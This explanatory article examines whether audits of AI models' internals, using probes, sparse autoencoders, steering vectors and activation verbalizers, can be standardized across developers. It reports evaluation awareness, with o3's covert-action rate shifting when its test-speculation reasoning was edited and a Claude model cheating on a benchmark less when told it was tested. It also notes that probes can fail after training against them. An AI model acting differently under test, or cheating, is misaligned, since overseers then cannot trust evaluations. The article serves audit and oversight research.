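# Can audits of AI models' internals be standardized when every developer's models differ inside?

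## What an audit of a model's internals is, and why differences between models matter

In an AI audit, a qualified outsider systematically checks an AI system, and its developer's claims about it, against a set of expectations. In most audits of leading models, the auditor has given the model questions or tasks and judged its answers. A mechanistic audit also uses evidence from inside the model, namely the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These numbers are arranged differently in every developer's models, so a tool that works on one model usually fails on the next. Even audits that judge only answers lack an agreed baseline. In September 2026, Krywko reported in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

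### Weights, layers and activations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A tokenizer first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. *QuaRot* (2024), a paper on making language models more efficient to run, describes the usual design as repeating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers add information from other tokens to each token's list, and feed-forward layers transform each list separately.

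The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets them, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer as it processes a piece of text, usually taken at a single token or averaged over several. Activations therefore change with the text. Auditors can also use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if a weight or an activation changed slightly.

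Auditors examine a model's activations because these can carry information that its answer leaves out. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as deception. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into entries from a learned dictionary, and activation verbalizers describe it in words.

### What an outside audit adds

Developers already test their own models extensively. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, a form of stress test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why such testing tends to fall short. Developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems, and members of a close-knit team may persuade each other to dismiss their doubts. Developers also have a conflict of interest,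 because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough also wants to release it on time.

Brundage works at AVERI, an organization that promotes such audits, so the argument comes from an interested party. Some evidence does support it. Before several releases, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

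Another benefit, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that an auditor who works with several companies can compare them and notice a problem they share. This is the benefit that depends on standardization, because the comparison is useful only if a given result means the same thing at each company.

### Three levels of access

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the developer gives them access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three terms from software testing and matches them to techniques.

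| Access | What the auditor can do | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and see outputs | Test sets, attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities or certain activations | Attacks guided by probabilities; simple probes, if activations are included |
| White-box | See and change all internals, including by fine-tuning (further training) | Attacks guided by gradients, the full range of tools for reading internals, searches for dormant capabilities |

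They also describe a variant in which the auditor can run any analysis but cannot copy the weights. A separate kind of access, which they call "outside-the-box", covers documents, code, training data and internal test results.

The boundaries are not settled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access and reserves white-box for auditors who can also change the mathematical objective used in training. Casper co-wrote both papers. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore may or may not include fine-tuning. The table uses the older boundary.

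### Why output tests are under strain

Black-box testing has some long-standing weaknesses. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Casper and colleagues point out that such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

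Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a newer difficulty. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model may state this recognition in its answer or written reasoning, or the recognition may be visible only in its internals. Recognition would do no harm if it didn't change the model's behavior. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for the ability to tell tests from real use, distinguishes that ability from the tendency to act on it.

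An experiment on OpenAI's model o3 shows what can happen when a model acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning during tests for covert actions. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research cites the result to argue for more access for evaluators like itself, but the experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it changed one thing and found an effect in both directions. It also required more than ordinary black-box access, since the testers had to rewrite the model's reasoning.

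Other models do not follow the same pattern. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

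About a week later, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test built around one artificial environment, and its author calls it very tentative. But if the distortion can vary this much in size and even in direction, an auditor cannot correct every model's score by subtracting the same amount.

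The problem already affects audits. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models, a probe could use the model's activations to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That minimum is modest, and some of the signal may come from the style of test prompts. Still, the result suggests that an auditor with access to activations could check whether a model recognizes a test even when it never says so.

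### What differs from one developer's model to the next

Models from different developers differ in at least these ways:

- Width, the number of entries in an activation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied two kinds of very small model, with widths of 64 and 512. Large commercial models have widths in the thousands.
- Depth, the number of layers. McCann's small models have two and six, so "layer 5" exists in one kind and not in the other.
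- Tokenizer. One model may split a sentence into twelve tokens and another into fifteen, and then the tenth token is a different piece of text in each.
- Architecture. Standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Hybrid-attention models do this in some layers and use a cheaper mechanism in others, for instance attention to recent tokens only, or a running summary of fixed size. Two layers at the same height in the stack may therefore do different kinds of work.
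- Training data, including the mix of languages, computer code and synthetic text.
- Post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a predictor of text into an assistant, through example answers and reinforcement learning.

Some of these differences prevent a tool from running. A probe built for a width of 512 has 512 coefficients, one for each entry of the activation, so it cannot be applied to an activation with 64 entries. Differences in data and post-training are harder to notice because the probe still runs and returns a number.

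### Same behaviour, different insides

Two models can match on every item in that list and give identical answers to every input, but still have different activations. A two-number example shows how.

In model A, an honest text produces the activation (0.2, 0.9) and a deceptive text produces (1.5, 0.8). An auditor builds a probe that flags any activation whose first coordinate is above 0.8. Model B is model A with its activation space rotated 90 degrees, so every point (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

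| | Honest text | Deceptive text | Does A's probe flag the deceptive text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.2, 0.9) | (1.5, 0.8) | Yes |
| Model B | (−0.9, 0.2) | (−0.8, 1.5) | No |
| Model B, rotation undone | (0.2, 0.9) | (1.5, 0.8) | Yes |

B gives the same answers as A because its next layer has turned as well. Suppose A's next layer multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and 1 and adds the results. The honest text gives 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3, and the deceptive text gives 3.8. In B the multipliers are −1 and 2, so the honest text gives −1 × (−0.9) + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3, and the deceptive text again gives 3.8. Everything after this point is the same in both models.

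Suppose a rotation Q turns an activation h into Qh. If the next layer's weights change from W to WQᵀ, where Qᵀ is the reverse rotation, the layer still computes (WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) works through this cancellation for the parts of a transformer, the standard design of language models, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a fully rotated language model gives the same outputs as the original. However, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LayerNorm, a step that some models use to rescale activations, subtracts their average and so singles out one direction, which an arbitrary rotation would disturb. Engineers also rotate models on purpose, as in *QuaRot*, to make compression easier. A developer could therefore break an auditor's probe by accident, without visibly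 changing the model's behaviour.

Rotation is the mildest change to a network's activations that can leave its outputs the same. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed two-layer networks simple enough to solve exactly, and showed that stretching and skewing the space of activations can also leave the outputs unchanged. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. They also found that networks with different functions can have similar activations. The results are more encouraging for auditors when a network has to tolerate small random errors in its weights. The task then fixes how similar the activations for any two inputs are, so only rotations and reflections remain possible.

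McCann's experiments suggest that separately trained models end up rotated relative to each other. The experiments used nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than always guessing the average would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two copies, reconstruction quality returned to within 0.025 of its original level, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The copies share one architecture and are tiny by current standards, and McCann lists testing models with more than 10 billion weights as future work. A rotation alone also cannot map between models of different widths.

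A rotation destroys no information, so a probe can still work afterward if someone rewrites it. In model B the correct rule is to flag a *second* coordinate above 0.8. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that any linear probe that uses all the coordinates has an exact equivalent after a rotation, but a single coordinate may become less predictive. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tested a similar contrast on artificial data with 64 coordinates, using 20 random coordinate changes that included stretches and shifts. A complete probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same scores within rounding error. A probe limited to its 50 original terms scored −18.3 on a measure where always guessing the average scores 0.

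Because A and B give identical outputs, black-box testing can't reveal the rotation between them, so an auditor has to record activations from B. The auditor also can't tell from the output of A's probe that it fails on B. The probe labels both of B's texts "not deceptive", as a working probe would if the model were never deceptive. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor needs a text already known to be deceptive.

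### Four things "standardize" can mean

People who call for standardized audits may want to standardize the instrument, the procedure, the required performance or the form of the report. The example of A and B shows how different these are.

Using the same instrument means applying one tool, with the same numbers in it, to every model. For example, the rule "flag a first coordinate above 0.8" works on A but misses the deceptive text in B.

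Under a common procedure, auditors repeat the same steps on each model, but the resulting tool differs from model to model. They might run the same set of honest and deceptive texts through every model, record activations halfway through its layers, fit a probe to them, and test the probe on held-out texts. The resulting rule would use the first coordinate for A and the second for B.

A performance requirement lets the auditor choose the tool and the steps but sets a score that the tool must reach on the model under audit. For example, a probe might have to catch 95% of deceptive texts while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest ones. The auditor would have to show that the tool reaches this score on that model before anyone accepts its readings as evidence, a step known as tool qualification.

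Under a common report format, every auditor must disclose the same items, such as the level of access, the layer examined, the test texts and the error rates.

Brundage and colleagues ask for three of the four, or something close to them. Their proposal has a standard sequence of steps from scoping to reporting, criteria fixed in advance for what counts as sufficient evidence, and a report that always states its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They do not ask for a common instrument. They argue that auditors should choose their own methods because companies learn to optimize for any fixed metric, and because standards take years to revise while AI changes within months. They concede that no accepted criteria are detailed enough yet, so the performance requirement is the least developed part of the plan. Without that requirement, two auditors could follow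 the same steps and fill in the same form even if only one of them used a probe that works on the model.

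## How a tool is fitted to one model, and what it costs

How much work an auditor must do for each new model depends on the tool. A probe, the simplest tool, requires fitting a few thousand parameters, while a full set of sparse autoencoders can have more parameters than the model itself.

### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation into a single score. To build one, an auditor collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, runs them through the model, and records the activation at one layer for each. A fitting routine then looks for weights that make the score

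w · x + b

positive for texts with the property and negative for the others. Here x is the activation, w is a list with one weight for each entry of x, and b is a single offset. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, built probes that detect harmful requests in four open models, with widths from 3,584 to 5,120. The labelled examples were 450 short prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Many of the safe prompts contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activation over its last eight tokens, rescaled every entry by its usual spread, and searched all layers for the layer that best separated safe prompts from unsafe ones. That layer was typically 17 or 18 in the two smaller models and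 40 or 43 in the two larger ones. Tsatsos used the same prompts and search for every model, but the resulting layer and weights differed between models.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector changes a model's activations, so using one requires white-box access. To make one, an auditor usually averages the model's activations on texts that show a trait and subtracts the average on texts that don't. The difference is a direction d with one number per entry of the activation. While the model is running, the auditor replaces an activation h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

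*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes steering vectors for evaluation awareness that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6. The vectors came from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Subtracting the vectors reduced signs of evaluation awareness, and adding them increased those signs. The size of the vectors has to be chosen carefully, because a vector that is too large makes the model's text incoherent. For Opus 4.6, a vector about a tenth the size of a typical activation generally kept the text coherent.

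### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors need a property that the auditor has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only a very large number of activations from one layer, without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds an offset, which gives every dictionary entry a score: W_enc x + b_enc.
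2. A selection rule sets most of the scores to zero. The result is a list f with few non-zero entries.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving entries, each multiplied by its score, to produce an approximate copy of the activation: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts both matrices to make the copy more accurate.

Two common selection rules are TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, and JumpReLU, which keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each entry. If four entries score 0.3, 2.1, 0.9 and 1.4, TopK with k = 2 keeps 2.1 and 1.4, while JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.8 also keeps 0.9. The number of active features can therefore vary from token to token under JumpReLU but not under TopK.

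With TopK, the main training objective is the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². JumpReLU also needs a penalty for using too many features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, minimized

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries and λ sets how heavily each one counts. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions and less accurate copies.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) noted in *Gemma Scope 2* that there was still no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of the result. They used two measures. One is the share of the variation in activations that the copies miss, and the other is how much worse the language model predicts text when the copies replace its real activations. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum score for SAEs would first have to choose a metric.

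A trained SAE's features are numbered but not named. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes two ways to find out what they represent. An auditor can compare how strongly each feature responds to texts with and without a given property, or have a language model read the passages that activate a feature most and summarize what they share. For example, when a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked the features by activation and found a strongly active one, number 6159, that represented Chinese text. Suppressing it kept the answer in English.

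McDougall and colleagues tested such summaries automatically by giving a language model a description of a feature and a shuffled list of passages, then asking which passages activated the feature. A description can pass this test and still be incomplete, because it covers when the feature is active but leaves out how the feature affects the model's output.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead uses the weights to calculate which tokens a feature makes more likely. This requires no collection of texts or second language model. In two Gemma 2 models, only about a quarter of features pointed to a coherent group of output tokens. That share depends on the researchers' chosen cut-offs, but it suggests that token meanings alone would leave much of a dictionary unlabelled.

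### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE copies an activation. It takes the input x to a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output y. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a selection rule and a decoder. Training minimizes ‖y − ŷ‖², the squared distance between the layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction ŷ.

Auditors can use transcoders to trace how features in one layer contribute to features in a later one. McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output so that the dictionary only has to represent the rest of the computation. Cross-layer transcoders, which describe many layers together, are much larger because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million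 and 1 billion weights.

### Activation verbalizers

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses and rebuilds activations, but it uses ordinary text in place of a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes building one from three copies of a language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

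Training has two stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize snippets of text. They used these summaries to train the verbalizer to turn activations into the matching summaries, and the reconstructor to turn summaries back into activations. Without this first stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor could accurately recover the activation. The NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variation in activations after the first stage, and the finished NLAs explained 60–80%.

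The reward does not require a description to be true. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other methods.

*Activation oracles* are verbalizers that answer specific questions, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested. Developers train them on activations for which the answer is already known. An oracle needs no reconstructor, but it can guess a plausible answer from the question.

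### What can stay the same between models

| Tool | Reusable | New for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts, fitting code | Activations, layer, weights, threshold |
| Steering vector | Contrasting prompts, code | Direction, layer, strength |
| SAE or transcoder | Training code, text collection, many settings | Encoder, decoder, feature labels |
| NLA | Training code, texts and their summaries, instructions | Verbalizer, reconstructor, layer, scaling of activations |

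Google DeepMind's two SAE projects show that much of a training procedure can carry over from one model to another. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues kept the learning rate, the batch size and the three positions within each layer that Lieberum and colleagues had used for Gemma 2. Both teams also rescaled activations to a common average size, which helps the same settings work at different layers. McDougall's team changed the penalty on active features and trained the SAEs for chat models partly on answers those models had written. Those answers are specific to each model, though the method for generating them can be reused.

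### How the cost grows

An SAE's encoder and decoder each contain one number for every pair of activation entry and dictionary entry. The total is therefore about 2 × width × dictionary size. For a model with width 4,096 and 32 layers, this gives:

| Tool | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 4,097 |
| Linear probes, all layers | 131,104 |
| SAE with 65,536 entries, one layer | about 537 million |
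| SAEs with 65,536 entries, all layers | about 17 billion |

These are the dimensions in *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion weights. One set of SAEs for this model is nearly twice as large as the model itself, and the Qwen team released two sets, one with 50 active features and one with 100. The release includes a separate SAE for every layer of seven models. Most of these SAEs have a dictionary 16 times as wide as the activation, so doubling the activation's width quadruples the size of each SAE.

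The largest published suites of SAEs come from Google DeepMind. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), the first suite took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at over 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs, mostly for two models.

Storage needs are large because each SAE learns from billions of activations. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one position in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues found it cheaper to store them than to run the model again for every SAE.

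By the team's figures, one SAE with about 131,000 entries processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion activations would take about 24 hours. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and the team trained SAEs at three positions in each. At that speed, training one SAE of this size for each of the 126 positions would occupy the eight chips for about 128 days, not counting the time needed to produce the activations.

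Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as the first suite, and over 1 trillion trained parameters. It covers models with up to 27 billion weights and includes transcoders as well as SAEs.

Much of this expense comes from trying to cover everything. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used SAEs with only 256 features on models of similar width, and each SAE took a few seconds to train on one graphics processor. An SAE that small can help with a narrow task, but it is a poor substitute for one with tens of thousands of features when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

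Verbalizers cost less to train than a full SAE suite but more to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma-3-27B in 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, those 576 processor-hours would cost about $1,700, excluding the first training stage. Activation oracles cost even less to train. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports 10 H100 hours of training for an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-weight Llama model.

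Once trained, however, an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. They also warn that training may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. A probe, by contrast, needs only one multiplication per activation entry, so an auditor can run it on every activation.

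### Labelling and the work that AI agents can do

The SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B have about 2.1 million features per set, far more than people could label by hand. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) used OpenAI models to describe the features of cross-layer transcoders and rate the descriptions, at an estimated $0.0235 per feature. At that price, labelling 2.1 million features would cost about $49,000. An auditor could instead label only the features that a particular test activates. In Llama-3.2-1B, a prompt activated features 4,188 times on average, and labelling each activation separately would cost about $98. The paper's method first selects the features that matter most to the model's output. Labelling at most 100 of these per prompt would cost at most $2.35.

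Checking labels is getting cheaper too. One common test asks a language model to predict from a label how active a feature will be on each token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that this costs $931 per 100,000 features with a scoring system called Jev, compared with an estimated $3,600 with a large Llama model. Jev's cost rises to $2,222 when the test grades activity on ten levels instead of two.

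AI agents can do more than label features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes an explanation for a feature, writes pairs of prompts to test it, and revises the explanation where it fails. A related agent, FeatureFinder, searches for features that distinguish groups of prompts. It also worked with the same settings on the raw neurons of a different kind of model, without an SAE. This suggests that one procedure could work across different models, although someone still has to supply the groups of prompts.

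*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the best feature for a given concept among more than 131,000 in a Gemma model, and compares their choices with features that experts selected. The agents start with Google DeepMind's finished dictionary, so they save labour only after the most expensive step, building the dictionary.

People also have to check the agents' work. To evaluate their auditing agent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 22 of its reports by hand and adjusted an automatic grader until it agreed with their grades. Using a tool faster also doesn't make it informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that activation oracles have not clearly improved such agents' performance.

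### When an update forces a refit

Even tools that take few resources to build would be a burden if every model update required new ones. Developers often build several models from one base model, the version before post-training. Evidence suggests that tools often still work after this training, though less well.

Reinforcement learning has changed activations surprisingly little in published tests. *SAEPO* (2026) applied the same SAE to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Of the 1,000 features most often active before, 94.3–97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterward. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features across 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of a model in training. The change was gradual, concentrated in about ten features, and larger in late layers. Because the *SAEPO* model is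 small, these results may understate the effect of a leading developer's longer training.

Compressing a model can also leave an SAE usable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and applied Google DeepMind's original SAE. The share of variation that the SAE missed rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with one method of choosing which weights to remove, and to 7.7% with a cruder one. An auditor would therefore need to know how the developer compressed the model.

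Tsatsos tested larger changes by fitting each probe to a base model and applying it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model, and a model trained on 800,000 examples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos measured AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, yet AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 from starting values of about 0.9. Probes fitted directly to the successors had AUCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred ones.

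The threshold was less stable than the ranking. On a second set of prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of them in the base models and 38–68% in the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples. An auditor could keep such a probe's weights after an update, but would have to reset the threshold and measure the error rates again. Three of the four model families were versions of Qwen2.5, which may be an unusually easy case.

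That caution comes from *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which applied SAEs from six base models to the corresponding chat models. Reconstruction generally became 7–8% worse. Most of the loss came from the switch to chat text, and only 2–3 points came from the change of model. The Qwen2.5 models lost very little, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data. That would make its base and chat models more alike.

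They also found that features often survived fine-tuning but became active in different contexts, which reconstruction scores can hide. In Gemma 2 2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful instructions in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model. If an auditor reuses the base model's feature labels for the chat model, some could be misleading even though the SAE still reconstructs activations well.

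How well an SAE transfers between models also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the chat version as newly trained ones at five of the six layers tested, but worse at the deepest layer.

When a tool must be refitted, auditors don't always have to train a new one. McDougall and colleagues took SAEs for base models and trained them further on chat data, which was faster than training new ones. Verbalizers may not need any further training. *Activation Oracles* applied its tools to fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of Claude, though they did not study it carefully.

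The case is harder when a developer trains a model against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score of an unchanged probe can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One remedy is to refit the probe on the same labelled examples after each training step. An outside auditor who reuses an old probe should therefore ask whether the developer had access to it during training.

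In all these cases, the auditor can test the old tool on labelled texts before deciding whether to replace it. Tsatsos recommends measuring the tool's performance directly, because the angle of rotation did not predict how well a probe would transfer. The old tool may not work on a new base model, which often has a new width or architecture. Tsatsos cites earlier work at Anthropic in which a direction for detecting planted behaviour worked across models with different hidden goals but the same base, and failed when the base changed. Developing a new tool may still take less computation than starting from scratch, since Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* that an SAE from a small model can reduce the computation needed to train one for a larger model.

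### Who can bear the cost

Auditors can afford to use probes. Tsatsos, an independent researcher with a small grant, tested them on models of up to 32 billion weights, after compressing the largest to fit in memory. The main expenses are good labelled texts and the staff time to check the results. When a model's weights are not public, access is a bigger obstacle than computing power.

The cost of full SAE suites, however, limited research outside industry, according to a 2024 paper by Lieberum and colleagues. The two largest suites discussed here come from the companies that made the models. A developer has the hardware, the weights and often the best training data. The Qwen team, for example, used in-house data that outsiders cannot obtain. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a partial alternative, in which SAEs for Qwen3 chat models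 were trained on a public collection of web text. Others could repeat that work, but only because Qwen3's weights are also public.

The cheapest arrangement would be for the developer to build one suite per base model and let every auditor use it. But the developer would then supply the tools for its own audit, which is the conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe. Auditors could reduce the risk by testing the suite on texts the developer has not seen and by fitting their own probes as a check. Alternatively, a state could pay for an independent suite. This would require access to the weights and new funding for each new base model, and five developers with different base models would need five suites.

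## How alike the internals of different models are

Auditors can reuse more of a tool on another developer's model if separately trained models form the same internal representations or mechanisms. The claim that they do is called universality. There is good evidence that capable models represent broadly the same inputs as similar to each other, but weaker evidence that they share individual features or compute with them in the same way.

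### Measuring similarity

To compare two models, researchers run the same inputs through both and compare how the activations relate to one another within each model. For example, they can check whether the activations for two recipes lie close together in both models and far from the activations for a legal contract. They don't compare activations entry by entry because models can differ in width and rotation.

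Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this for all pairs of inputs at once. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Let X be a table of the first model's activations, with one row per input and one column per entry of the activation, and let Y be the same table for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, the most common version is

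CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from listing the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model and measuring how nearly proportional the two lists are. A score of 1 means exactly proportional.

Suppose three inputs have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in one model. If a second model's activations are the same points rotated by 90 degrees, or with every number doubled, CKA between the two models is 1. If only the first coordinate is tripled, CKA falls to 0.85.

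Braun and colleagues showed that such a stretch can also leave a network's outputs unchanged, so two models with a lower CKA may still compute the same thing. Switching to a measure that also disregards stretches creates another problem, because Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such measure stops distinguishing between models once their width reaches the number of inputs. For models with widths in the thousands, an auditor would learn nothing from applying such a measure to a thousand texts.

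The other common measure uses mutual nearest neighbours. For each input i, researchers find the k inputs closest to it in model A, called N_A(i), and the k closest in model B, called N_B(i). The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where n is the number of inputs. If an input has ten neighbours in each model and four of them are the same, it contributes 0.4. The measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours and takes no account of how far away they are.

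| Change to one model's activations | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same |
| Multiplying every number by the same amount | Same | Same |
| Stretching one direction | Usually falls | Can fall |
| Changing distances but keeping their order | Can fall | Same |

Neither measure provides a way to convert one model's activations into the other's. Even if two models had a perfect CKA score, an auditor would still have to find the rotation between their activations before a probe for one could work on the other.

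### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of universality. It argues that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, even when the networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them.

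Huh and colleagues give two main reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well across many tasks than across a few, so general-purpose training leaves models less room to differ. Larger networks can also represent more functions, so two of them are more likely to both reach the best one. If the hypothesis is right, the most capable models would be the easiest to audit with shared tools.

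Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike inside. They also compared language models with image models, using captions and their matching pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models had more neighbours (the items a model represents most similarly) in common with the image models. But the highest overlap was 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

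Specialized systems may be exceptions to this convergence, and some of the similarity between models may reflect researchers' shared habits and hardware. The second possibility matters for audits because even a very capable model could have unusual internals if its developer chose an unusual design.

### The dispute over the evidence

Three papers in 2026 challenged the evidence or its interpretation, and a fourth disputed their criticism. Most of their experiments compare language models with image models. This is a harder test than an auditor of language models needs, but the lessons about measurement also apply to comparisons between language models.

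Unrelated models don't score zero on similarity tests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for models of width d tested on n inputs, the CKA expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Wider models therefore score higher on the same test even if they have nothing in common. For the overlap between k nearest neighbours, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

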